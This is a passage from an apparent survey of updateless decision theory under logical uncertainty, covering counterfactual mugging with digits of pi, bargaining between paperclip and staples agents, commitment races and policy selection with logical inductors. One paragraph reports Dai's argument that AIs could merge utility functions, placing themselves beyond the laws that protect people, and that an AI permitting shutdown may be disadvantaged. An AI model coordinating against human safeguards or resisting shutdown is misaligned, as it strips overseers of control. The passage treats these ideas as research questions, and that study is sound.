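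Slepnev reports that this gives the intended answers "given a suitable prior", but someone still has to choose the theories and their weights. If Omega brought the same offer every week, the agent would also have to decide how long to keep acting as though it knew no more than its makers did.

### Is the other branch merely unrealised, or impossible?

Nesov designed the digit version to attack a natural objection to paying, which is that the coin could have landed heads, whereas the 10,000th digit could never have been odd. If the universe is deterministic, the coin couldn't have landed heads either. In both cases, the agent considers two possibilities only because it doesn't know enough about the world, for the coin, or about the result of a calculation, for the digit.

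The reply is fair but incomplete, because the coin and the digit still differ. Everything the agent knew before the toss was consistent with both heads and tails, whereas what it knew about pi was consistent with only one answer. A reader of Slepnev's essay explained why this matters for UDT, which starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. An agent that observes "tails" learns only where it is in that collection, but an agent that proves the digit is even learns what the collection contains. The proof can therefore change the value of the whole policy, and on this view the agent shouldn't pay. The reader admitted not knowing how an agent should balance its evaluation before the proof against its evaluation afterwards.

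Wei Dai suggested a way to pay without believing that pi could have been different. Suppose that Omega works by editing subroutines. When the agent's subroutine returns "even", the agent may be the original program looking at an even digit, or it may be an edited copy that Omega is running because the digit is odd. It can't tell which, so it doesn't know the digit and should act accordingly. This is a good answer if Omega runs edited copies, but it doesn't help if Omega only compares proofs, because then there is no copy that the agent could be.

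Another option is to pick the digit's position by lottery. The agent can then compare being asked about position 10,000 with being asked about position 10,001, and both situations are possible. Nesov treats this as a perfect analogy with the coin. The lottery also helps because an Omega that knows pi could otherwise pick only positions with even digits and collect $100 from every payer, much like the opponent who offers only primes. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. Without either safeguard, a credence of one half in "even" doesn't justify paying.

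### From a digit of pi to the number 0

One reply to *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* argues against paying by replacing the digit with a simpler fact. Suppose Omega says, "0 is even, so please give me $100. Had 0 been odd, I would have paid you $10,000." Few people would pay. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay in the digit case but not in this one has to explain the difference, and it can't be that the digit is unknown, because the agent knows both facts by the time Omega asks for the money. If the agent should pay in both cases, its defenders have to say what a world in which 0 is odd would be like.

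The same commenter then concluded that these questions have no objective answer, because what Omega computes depends on how its programmer wrote it. An agent that knew Omega's code and stood to gain enough would rewrite itself so that Omega reached the favourable verdict. Different Omegas reward different rewrites, so an agent with any decision procedure would choose to change it in some of these problems.

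Nesov still maintained that changing "0 is even" is the same kind of operation as changing a digit of pi, only much harder, because so much of what a mind does depends on which numbers are even. The digit has few connections to anything else the agent knows, so Omega can isolate it.

A more convincing answer came from the discussion of Slepnev's essay. A logical fact can replace a coin only if it is harder to settle than the agent's own behaviour. Nobody writing a successor thinks there is a one-half probability that 0 is even, so the argument about successors doesn't apply to 0. Comparing proofs gives a similar result. "0 is odd" leads to a contradiction in a line or two, and from there to any conclusion, so the proof that follows the agent's program has no advantage.

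But the two tests of hardness can disagree, because the successor argument depends on what the AI knew when it wrote P, while the comparison of proofs depends on what proofs exist. Suppose that the parity of the digit has a three-line proof that nobody has found. The AI still has a credence of one half, so it still wants P to pay, but an Omega that compares proofs may now find that "P refuses" has the shorter proof. Wei Dai made a similar complaint about the method, that it penalises an agent for a short proof the agent could do nothing about.

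The value of paying also depends on how much credence the agent gives the impossible branch. Suppose Omega asks for $10 because the first digit of 2^65,536 is even (it is 2), and would have paid $9 if it had been odd. At even odds, a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But the first digits of large powers follow Benford's law, which makes small digits more common, and under that law the chance of an even first digit is only about 39.1%. Paying is then worth 0.609 × $9 − 0.391 × $10, or about $1.57. An agent that already knows the first digit has to work out what it would have believed without that knowledge, including whether it would have known Benford's law.

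Some of these troubles come from Omega, not from logical uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* describes a card game with the same structure but no predictor. Alice gets a high or a low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his credence p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she does best to show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will be certain that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she gets a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

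A computer could instead deal the card using a fixed calculation whose result neither player can predict. The card would then be a logical coin, and Alice should still hide a low card, even though it was mathematically impossible for her to get a high one. Bob doesn't know the result when he states his credence, so he needs to know only how Alice plays and doesn't need a theory of impossible worlds. Omega, by contrast, knows that the digit is odd and has to reason as if it were even. So acting on a policy after the mathematics is settled can make sense in an ordinary game, but the reasoning becomes obscure when a predictor already knows the answer.

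### A calculator that is usually right

Nesov later devised a puzzle about whether learning a mathematical fact is like seeing a coin land. A student must say on a test whether Q, a formula too complicated to work out by hand, is even. She has a calculator that is right 99% of the time and whose errors are random. It shows "even", so she is 99% sure that Q is even and writes that down. Omega then asks her to decide what it will write on her test sheet in the case where the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula.

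By updateless reasoning, the student should have Omega write "odd" on the other sheet, although she is nearly certain that Q is even. This reasoning uses her credences from before she used the calculator, when there was a 49.5% chance that Q was odd and the calculator would show "odd", and only a 0.5% chance that Q was even and it would show "odd". Writing "odd" on the other sheet and "even" on her own gives the right answer 99% of the time, while writing "even" on both is right only half the time. A student who reasons from her current credences might instead choose "even" for the other sheet, because Q is the same number in both cases and she is 99% sure that it is even.

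This assumes that Omega appears only when the display shows "even". One reader supposed instead that Omega visits a case at random and copies the display it finds there onto every sheet. Copying is then right 99% of the time, just as often as leaving each sheet alone, but it makes the student's sheets either all right or all wrong.

The case with the other display is possible, unlike a world where pi has a different digit, because the calculator makes random errors. The puzzle is why the student may rely on what she saw when answering in her own case but not in the other. Nesov sharpened the puzzle by giving her a method that fails once in a trillion times, while the only evidence in the other case is an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten. Updateless reasoning still favours writing the old calculator's answer on the other sheet. On that view, even a proof is like a reading from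 a very reliable instrument.

If that is right, an agent that has calculated the 10,000th digit has made an observation. UDT already chooses its policy without updating on observations, so the agent should pay Omega. Anyone who thinks a proof also removes a world from consideration entirely has a reason to refuse. Nesov's example makes this disagreement precise but doesn't settle it. He noted that the updateless calculation gives an answer but doesn't explain the student's strong sense that she knows Q is even.

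### When refusing costs money either way

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. This removes an excuse available in the original game, where an agent that refuses after tails can say that paying would only help someone who doesn't exist.

The same game works with a digit of pi, as long as Omega predicts what the agent would do if told the opposite parity. If the agent believes what it hears, it has four policies.

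| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if told "even" | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only if told "odd" | $10,000 | −$100 |

An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead of one that never does, whatever the digit is. Supporters of paying conclude that an agent shouldn't judge its choice only by the case it is in.

The example supports paying in the original game less than it appears to. Someone can pay here because payers are better off in the actual case, and still refuse when the benefit goes entirely to a case that isn't actual. An evidential decision theorist may also pay here without adopting a policy, if she treats her choice after "even" as good evidence of what she would do after "odd". One could weaken that link by having Omega ask for $200 in one case and $100 in the other, so that the two decisions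 are no longer exact copies.

The table also leaves out agents that check whether Omega's statement is true. Omega makes its prediction by giving the agent a false statement, which such an agent can detect. Matching pays $100 in the real case and refuses in the imagined one, so it loses $100 whatever the digit is. Contrary refuses in the real case and pays in the imagined one, so it always collects the full $10,000.

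## Two agents bargaining over a digit that both can check

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) turns Omega's offer about the digit, which concerned one agent's money, into a deal between two agents with different goals. One cares only about how many paperclips exist, and the other only about how many staples. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and finds it is odd, so it creates a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and puts the paperclip agent in control. If the digit had been even, Omega would have created a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and put the staples agent in control.

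The paperclip agent calculates the digit itself and gets the same answer. The staples agent then asks it to hand over the universe, arguing that before they knew the digit, the paperclip agent would have wanted to sign a deal under which whoever got control gave it to the other.

| What they know | Arrangement | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | Whoever gets control keeps it | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^9 |
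| Nothing about the digit | Whoever gets control hands it over | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^19 |
| The digit is odd | The paperclip agent keeps control | 10^10 | 0 |
| The digit is odd | The paperclip agent hands it over | 0 | 10^20 |

Whichever agent gets control gets a universe that suits the other's goal. So before they know the digit, a deal to hand over control is worth ten billion times as much to each of them as no deal. Their credences don't have to be close to one half, since the paperclip agent gains from signing as long as its credence in "even" is above about one in ten billion. But once it knows the digit is odd, it can only lose by handing over control, because it would give up all its paperclips for staples it doesn't value.

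The deal also requires that the staples agent would have kept its side if the digit had been even. Readers thought Dai was assuming this, since there is no point in trading with an agent whose behaviour is unknown. One reader concluded that if the two agents reason alike, they need neither Omega nor a request. The paperclip agent should then give up control as soon as it learns, perhaps from astronomy, that its universe is better for staples, though the reader found this hard to accept.

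### Does the even case still count?

Vladimir Nesov, who devised the one-agent offer, at first thought that the paperclip agent should keep control. If a coin toss had decided the matter, an agent that saw heads and an agent that saw tails could coordinate only by reasoning from what they both knew, which would not include the result. But a digit of pi is the same for everyone who calculates it, so both agents can use it to work out a joint plan, and that plan should favour the only case that is mathematically possible. The staples agent has nothing to offer in that case, so the paperclip agent should "take the whole pie".

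Dai replied with a version of the argument about writing a successor. If the paperclip agent could rewrite itself before it could calculate the digit, it would gain by becoming an agent that hands over control. Dai asked which decision theory could justify refusing.

This persuaded Nesov that something was wrong with his answer. While neither agent knows the digit and both intend to hand over control, the paperclip agent expects 5 × 10^19 paperclips. Suppose they both instead calculate the digit and act on it. If it is odd, the paperclip agent keeps control and gets 10^10 paperclips. If it is even, the staples agent keeps control and the paperclip agent gets nothing. Whatever the digit is, learning it leaves both agents with far less than they expected.

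A lone agent never expects to lose by getting free information, because it can always act as it would have without it. Here an agent can lose because of what the other learns. Each can get the large prize only as a gift, and an agent that knows it is in control has no reason to give. Similarly, Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes that a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but not after lightning has struck the house.

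Nesov then tried counting four agents, two for the real digit and two for the impossible one. If all four set aside everything they don't have in common, including the digit, they would agree to hand over control. Later he argued the opposite. Only an agent that doesn't yet know it is in control would give the 10^20 away, so an informed agent that keeps control isn't wasting anything that was available. He soon withdrew this argument too, telling Dai that he was confused and no longer knew how to make such decisions. Dai answered that he was "in a similar state".

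Another participant offered a reason to hand over control that doesn't involve impossible digits. About half of all digits are even, so the agent can think of itself as settling many similar deals at once. Suppose 1,000 such universes each depend on a different digit, and half of those digits are odd. If every agent keeps control, the universes produce 5 × 10^12 paperclips and as many staples. If every agent hands it over, they produce 5 × 10^22 of each.

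Nesov objected that this is a different problem. Keeping control is best for each universe separately, but handing it over is best for all of them together, so anyone asking what is best for all of them should say so. The other participant agreed, and Nesov seems right. In the restated problem, the answer depends on ordinary facts. The paperclip agent needs to know whether the other universes exist, whether the agents in them decide as it does, and whether Omega picked the digits fairly. If all three are true, it can hand over control even while certain that its own digit is odd.

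### How much ignorance to assume

Anyone who holds that agents should honour deals they would have made in ignorance must specify how much ignorance to assume. Dai asked what deal the paperclip agent would have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1+1=2. The payoffs make this question harder to dismiss, because even an agent with a credence of one in a billion that the first digit is even would gain from the deal.

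One suggestion was that the agent should honour only deals about facts its programmers didn't know when they could first have bound it to a policy. If they knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, the agent should honour deals about the millionth digit but not the first. This rule agrees with the successor argument, and it clearly excludes deals about whether 1+1=2.

But if the paperclip agent's programmers had known the digit and the staples agent's programmers hadn't, the paperclip agent's programmers would have refused to sign, so the staples agent can't appeal to a deal that both sides would have made. The rule also makes the agent's behaviour depend on an accident, since two identical paperclip agents would act differently if only one's programmers had happened to look up the digit.

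Dai also asked whether, if the staples agent is wrong, the two should refuse to swap even before they know the digit. It is hard to believe that they should, since both expect to gain so much. A natural compromise is to agree to the swap if asked before learning the digit and refuse if asked afterwards, as people do with insurance. An agent that follows this rule has a reason to bind itself to as many good deals as it can before it learns anything more.

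### Merging two sets of values

In Dai's practical example, two people are building an AI together and want different things from it. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could pursue each of their goals. They can combine their utility functions into a weighted average now, or program in both functions and let the AI set the weights later by some bargaining formula.

In the paperclip problem, suppose the two agents merge before they know the digit, with the utility function ½ × paperclips + ½ × staples. The merged agent will make 10^20 of whichever item its universe is better suited to making. This carries out the swap without either agent having to keep a promise, and each expects 5 × 10^19 of the item it wants.

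Suppose they wait instead, and the formula gives each side half of the universe once they know the digit. The paperclip side then gets 5 × 10^9 paperclips if the digit is odd and 5 × 10^19 if it is even, or about 2.5 × 10^19 on average. Waiting halves what each side could have expected, but it guarantees that both get something.

Merging early looks worse if the two sides are wrong about what they don't know. Staples might turn out to be far easier to make than paperclips whatever the digit is. With equal weights, the merged agent would then make only staples, and the paperclip side would have given up everything for no chance of a gain. A reader of Dai's essay similarly concluded that a person with conflicting values perhaps shouldn't merge them until she knows more. Another replied that keeping them separate is the safe default because it throws no information away. But keeping them separate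 also gives up the gain from the swap.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai later argued that AIs will probably cooperate more easily than people can, for example by merging their utility functions. Merged AIs wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people couldn't rely on the same laws to protect them. An AI that lets people shut it down might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a disadvantage.

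Forethought calculates how quickly the gain from a deal shrinks as the parties learn more. In its example, two great powers compete for 10,000 units of resources, and the loser is left with 1. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If each has an even chance of winning, the contest is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, and an equal split would give it 5,000. If p is the probability that the first power wins, the surplus from a deal is

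S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

This is what remains after each side gets just enough to make it indifferent between the deal and the contest.

| Probability that the first power wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 879 |

News may move p towards one half or away from it, but a rational agent can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average. Because the surplus falls faster the further p is from one half, news can only reduce the expected surplus. This is a gradual version of what happens when the paperclip and staples agents calculate the digit.

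Forethought also gives a mathematical example, in which one researcher's work depends on an unproved conjecture being true and another's depends on its being false. They agree that whoever turns out to be right will pay the other. The main objection Forethought considers is that people may make such deals too early, before they are wise enough. It suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future claims, and cancelling deals that rested on a mistake. Cancelling is delicate because the losing party will be tempted to blame bad reasoning when it was only unlucky. Learning the digit can't be enough to justify cancelling, since no deal of this kind would then survive.

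### What an agent gives up by learning

The paperclip agent also has a reason not to calculate the digit before it signs. If the staples agent sees the calculation, it may suspect that the paperclip agent will sign only if the digit is even, and so refuse to sign. In 2024 Martín Soto argued that agents face this trade-off with every logical fact. Learning the fact helps an agent choose well, but if its actions depend on what it learns, it may lose the benefits of following one policy in every case, and other agents may be able to exploit the dependence.

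Soto argues that an agent loses the advantage if it learns everything and decides afterwards which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on all the facts. If the decision doesn't depend on them, the agent is ignoring what it has learned. He allows an exception for an agent that can foresee exactly when a fact will matter. It could commit in advance to using the digit to answer a quiz question but not to decide on Omega's offer. Usually an agent can't foresee this, and it may not even know which facts it is about to learn.

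The paperclip and staples agents have little to gain by holding out in their swap, less than agents in most bargains. Each would do best by keeping control while the other hands it over, but that outcome is worth only 5 × 10^9 more than the fair deal, or one part in ten billion.

Suppose two agents must each insist or yield. If only one insists, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both yield, they get 6 each, and if both insist, they get −50 each. An agent that looks first and then responds sensibly will never get −50. But an opponent that knows this will insist and leave it with 2. So the agent considers committing to insist before it looks. If its credence that the other will yield is q, committing is worth 10q − 50(1 − q), and yielding is worth 6q + 2(1 − q). Committing is better if q is above about 0.93. If both agents start with q = 0.95, both will commit and get −50.

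More thought might have corrected their credences. But Soto points out that thinking about what an opponent will do is a rough way of observing its move, and the opponent can exploit that too. So each agent has a reason to commit before it thinks.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this as a race among agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect them to work, and they give in to credible threats regardless of the history behind them. An agent therefore gains if others learn of its commitments before they make their own. The order of commitments depends on which ones each agent knows about or has worked out when it chooses, not on clock time. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents are under pressure to do it early, when they know least.

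In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different, equally respectable formulas for fairness. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into war. He expects AIs to make such commitments more easily than people do, because they can alter their own code. He isn't certain the problem is serious. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

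DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains more exactly why an agent might choose not to look. Alice and Bob each write a program to bargain for them, and Bob could read Alice's program on a trusted server before he finishes his own. Alice can add a clause that demands more if Bob has read her program, since an agent that looks first is probably planning to adapt. If Bob expects such a clause, he may prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict. The same problem arises if his program lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. Sharing a decision theory isn't enough either, because Alice and Bob may still model the situation differently or notice different evidence. DiGiovanni concludes only that the ability to make detailed commitments doesn't rule out conflict.

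### Replies to the trade-off

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning harms it only if another agent accepts a loss to punish it for learning. An updateless paperclip agent, for example, could calculate the digit and still hand over control. Soto agreed that updateless agents may learn, but replied that they still have to decide in advance which actions will depend on which facts. They decide this from their priors, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

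Yudkowsky also thinks that only foolish agents get caught in commitment races. Suppose he and another agent are dividing $10. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other agent demands $6 and has committed to leaving both with nothing if he refuses. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 to the other agent, however early it committed, so it gains nothing by demanding more than $5.

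This rule also limits the damage when agents disagree about fairness. If each thinks it deserves $6, each regards $4 as fair for the other and will accept a demand for $6 slightly less than two-thirds of the time. They lose the whole $10 in about a third of their dealings, which is expensive but much better than never reaching a deal. However, the rule deters only agents that respond to incentives, and some may already have committed to their demands. Dai said he didn't know how to turn the rule into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic difficulty he couldn't resolve.

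In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* replied more confidently that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating its opponents until it had made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claimed only that the proposed scheme might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

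Another commenter on Soto's essay proposed that an agent should be updateless about observations such as coin flips but should update on everything it calculates, so it never has a reason to avoid thinking. The paperclip agent would then keep its universe, unless it had bound itself earlier. The commenter accepted such losses in exchange for a simpler theory. Soto doubted that calculating and observing can be sharply distinguished, and he saw no guarantee that other agents would respect the distinction.

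In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), agents keep to their policies but revise their priors when they become aware of possibilities they had never conceived of. They then reassess their commitments using the revised priors. For example, an AI that had vowed to punish anyone who violated one standard of fairness could reconsider after becoming aware of a second standard it had never imagined. The paperclip agent, however, was aware from the start that the digit could be odd or even. Calculating the digit reveals no new possibility, so the agent would still hand over control.

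## The same digit every week: when to stop acting on old ignorance

An agent that pays Omega $100 because it once didn't know a digit of pi makes a single sacrifice. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines that Omega returns every week, forever, with the same offer about the same digit. The digit is even, so Omega asks for $100 each time. If it had been odd, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week that it predicted the agent would have paid if the digit were even.

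Demski discounts later payments so that an endless series of them has a finite total. Suppose money loses 1% of its value with each week of delay. A dollar a week forever is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or $100. A policy of always paying costs $10,000 in today's money if the digit is even and brings in $1,000,000 if it is odd. At a credence of one half, the policy is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $10,000 = $495,000, which is 100 times the $4,950 of the single offer. Discounting multiplies the gain and the cost by the same factor, so no discount rate can turn a good policy into a bad one. Judged by the prior, each week of paying also adds a positive amount, so stopping early never helps, and if UDT pays once, it pays forever.

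Demski expects many readers to accept the first few payments and balk at the hundredth, when the agent has given up $10,000 for the sake of a case it can prove impossible. But in the comments on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the same essay under another title, one reader was content to pay every week. Another compared the series to a single offer with a recurring charge, and the arithmetic supports that comparison. Demski granted that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition. His stronger argument is about how an agent comes to know that it is facing Omega.

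### A prior with lizards in it

Thought experiments give the agent a prior that fits the problem, in which the digit is equally likely to be odd or even and Omega is honest. A real agent has to learn such things from experience, so it must start with a broad prior that gives some credence to many possible worlds, including very strange ones. An updateful agent discards the strange worlds as evidence comes in, but UDT keeps all of them because it continues to choose its policy by the prior.

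In Demski's example, the prior assigns probability ½ to Earth and ½ to a world of lizards who value updateful behaviour for its own sake. The lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth. For a single offer, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards give. If they give more than $4,950, UDT refuses, and it keeps refusing no matter how much evidence it collects that it is on Earth.

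Omega's rival had the same effect on the single offer. The reply that such rivals are probably rare seemed enough there, but it assumes that someone has already given the agent a sensible prior. A broad prior includes lizards and rivals unless someone removes them.

One reader objected that ordinary Bayesians have this problem too. An agent might start out confident that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so go hungry in an orchard. Demski replied that evidence can lower an updateful agent's credence in the god, and its makers can correct its estimates of what abstaining is worth. But UDT's choice depends only on how much weight the lizards had in the prior, which neither remedy changes. A prior that favours simple hypotheses may help somewhat, because singling out Earth takes extra detail, but the lizards might reward agents that refuse Omega in any world.

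Another reader suggested that the strange worlds would cancel out, since there could also be lizards who reward paying. Demski admitted that he had overstated how often a broad prior would lead UDT to the wrong choice, but he doubted that everything cancels. If the rewards are large, a small difference in probability is enough to change the choice. Suppose the prior assigns 1% probability to lizards who pay $5 million for refusing, 0.9% to lizards who pay the same for paying, and the rest to Earth. Refusing then has an expected value of $50,000. Paying has an expected value of about $49,856, with $45,000 from the second group of lizards and $4,856 from Earth, so UDT still refuses.

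### Two conditions on learning

Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the credences it would have if it updated on everything it had learned by week n. Demski defines two conditions.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the ones UDT recommends with Pₙ as the prior.
- **Eventual Learning:** at time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as the prior, where f(t) increases without limit.

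Eventual Learning lets an agent act on old ignorance only for a while. If f(t) = t, the agent is simply updateful, so Demski has a slower schedule in mind. Suppose the agent acts on what it knew at half its present age and is ten years old when Omega first calls. It pays for about 520 weeks, a total of about $52,000, and stops when it is twenty. If Omega used a new digit each week, the agent would never stop, because it would always have learned that week's digit too recently. If it had learned by the age of one that it was on Earth, it would ignore the lizards from the age of two.

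Learning-UDT can't guide an agent when the digit repeats. The best policy is to pay every week according to P₀, but to refuse every week according to P₁, which already includes the digit. No agent can eventually do both, so no agent with this prior can meet the condition. If the digit is new each week, P₀ and Pₙ agree about every digit after week n, and an agent that always pays meets the condition, so Learning-UDT is mainly a test of the prior.

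| Weekly offer | UDT with the original prior | Learning-UDT | Eventual Learning at half the agent's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new digit each week | Pays forever | Pays | Pays |
| The same digit each week | Pays forever | No agent can meet it | Pays for years, then stops |
| A new digit each week, with generous lizards in the prior | Refuses forever | No agent can meet it | Refuses at first, then pays |

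Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can fail to learn, even though anyone applying UDT to a problem assumes that the agent has learned what the problem is. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He leaves open whether a broad prior can satisfy Learning-UDT. Such a prior would have to limit how much an agent's acts in one case can affect its payoff in another, and he concedes that nothing in reality guarantees this limit.

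He also sketches a way for the agent to pay only some of the time, by treating the two cases as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times about the same digit and the agent starts with $500. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases instead of the average.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth if odd | Final wealth if even | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
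| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice. The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which multiplies each side's gains over having no deal. Demski sets the no-deal outcome at $0 for both cases. But an agent that refuses Omega keeps its $500, and if we count gains from there, the even case can only lose from a deal. Demski acknowledges that the odd case has nothing to offer in return, and he imagines the payments as part of a larger bargain. He calls the analysis "hand-wavy", and the table does depend on that bargain, which nobody has described.

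### Looking for a prior about mathematics

So far the agent has had a prior about the digit to go back to, but an agent that gets its credences from a logical inductor has no such prior. This is the second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Garrabrant illustrates it with a game of many rounds. In each round the agent sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then takes either $5 or $10. A predictor doesn't see the bit but is far more powerful than the agent in every other way. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

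The best policy is to take the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1, which earns ½ × $5 + ½ × $110 = $57.50 a round. An agent that learns from its rewards will take the $10 every time and earn $10 a round. When the bit is 0, the agent gains nothing from the prediction, so taking the $5 only loses money. When the bit is 1, the agent no longer controls what it would have done on a 0. Garrabrant compares the game to poker, where a player has to play her weak hands in a way that lets her win more with her strong ones.

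UDT would go back to the credences it had before it saw the bit. A logical inductor's early credences are no use for this, because its first prices can be anything. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls these early beliefs a "terrible" prior, since the best policy under them would be more or less arbitrary.

In *Universal Inductors*, Garrabrant hoped to build a logically updateless version of UDT from a new kind of inductor. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that is never given any theorems. Its credences obey the laws of probability at every stage, and it can update on a theorem by ordinary conditioning, so it does have a prior to return to. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this is the wrong sort of prior. The inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, but not about what calculations produce. It gives higher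 probability to sequences with shorter descriptions. A short program can print the digits of pi, whereas a sequence that follows pi for a million digits and then departs from it takes longer to describe. A powerful universal inductor that has been given the start of pi is therefore already almost certain of the distant digits.

Such an agent can do suspiciously well against Omega. In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Omega pays $2 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0. If the agent knows the digit is 1, it adopts a policy of paying, which costs nothing because Omega won't ask for the dollar. If it knows the digit is 0, it adopts a policy of refusing. It therefore gets the $2 whenever the digit is 1 and never pays the $1. This works only if the agent still knows the real digit when Omega imagines a different one. Inside the inductor, many traders calculate pi in different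 ways, some of them disguised, and Omega can't edit them all. One inductor may get the $2 while another gets nothing, only because Omega found more of the second one's calculations. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair to the agent, which is reasonable if Omega works by editing the agent's calculations.

The essay also offers a useful rule that an agent should learn everything Omega's hypothetical leaves unchanged before choosing a policy. Suppose one bit matches a second bit 75% of the time. Omega will pay $2 if the second bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if it were 0. Always paying is worth 50 cents. Looking at the first bit and being willing to pay only when it is 1 is worth ½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1), or 62.5 cents. But if Omega changes both bits when it imagines the other case, the agent does better by choosing before it looks.

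Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a coin of unknown bias that Omega tosses several times as a demonstration. If Omega asks what the agent would have done after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. If Omega considers all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses it saw. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, updating on them whenever that does no harm. For a digit of pi, this requires knowing how much other mathematics Omega leaves unchanged, and nobody has a general account of that.

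### Choosing a policy early and cheaply

An agent can also do without a proper prior and use a rough one. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, from May 2017, had offered a substitute for updatelessness that relied on a theory of logical counterfactuals nobody had yet worked out. That December Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed something simpler:

1. Run a logical inductor for a short time.
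2. Use its early prices to choose a policy, in the form of a program.
3. Run the inductor for much longer.
4. Give the later prices to the program, which picks the act.

The agent can still use what it learns, because the program has access to the later prices. The agent pays Omega as long as the short first stage can't work out the digit, and it learns to take the $10 bill instead of the $5 one.

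Suppose the agent repeats this procedure every week for the same digit and makes the first stage a little longer each time. Eventually the first stage is long enough to calculate the digit, and the agent stops paying. This has much the same effect as Eventual Learning, but depends on the amount of calculation instead of the agent's age.

The procedure doesn't specify how long the first stage should be. With a short first stage, the agent pays on more digits but chooses its policy using cruder beliefs. Lengthening the stage improves those beliefs, but the agent may learn something it would have been better off not knowing. Demski called the procedure a "dirty trick" for this reason. A reader suggested using an even earlier stage to choose how to use the next one. A later commenter replied that each added stage protects the agent from knowing too much but gives more influence to its silliest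 beliefs. On this view there is no general solution, because an agent could set the right length only if it already knew which facts it would want to use.

The procedure also seems to fail on the Troll Bridge problem. The agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up only if the agent is crossing as one of its random tests. The agent comes to believe that crossing is always bad, through an argument from Löb's theorem like the one that leads an agent to take the $5. It then crosses only as a test, so the troll blows up the bridge every time and confirms the belief. Shortening the first stage only delays this, provided the stage keeps growing. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, and one reader doubted it. Demski also noted that the agent can't keep thinking about which policy to follow once it has chosen one, a drawback that doesn't depend on the proof.

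By 2019, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he thought there was a more basic problem. Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, so an agent that refuses to update has to decide before it has thought, and no theory guarantees that its beliefs will be any good by then. He still favoured updatelessness about empirical facts but doubted that it made sense for logical ones, though he disliked treating the two so differently. He raised the possibility of training an agent to give UDT's answers where they are right, without fixing a prior for it to follow. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* also lists logical updatelessness as an unsolved problem.

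### Revising the prior itself

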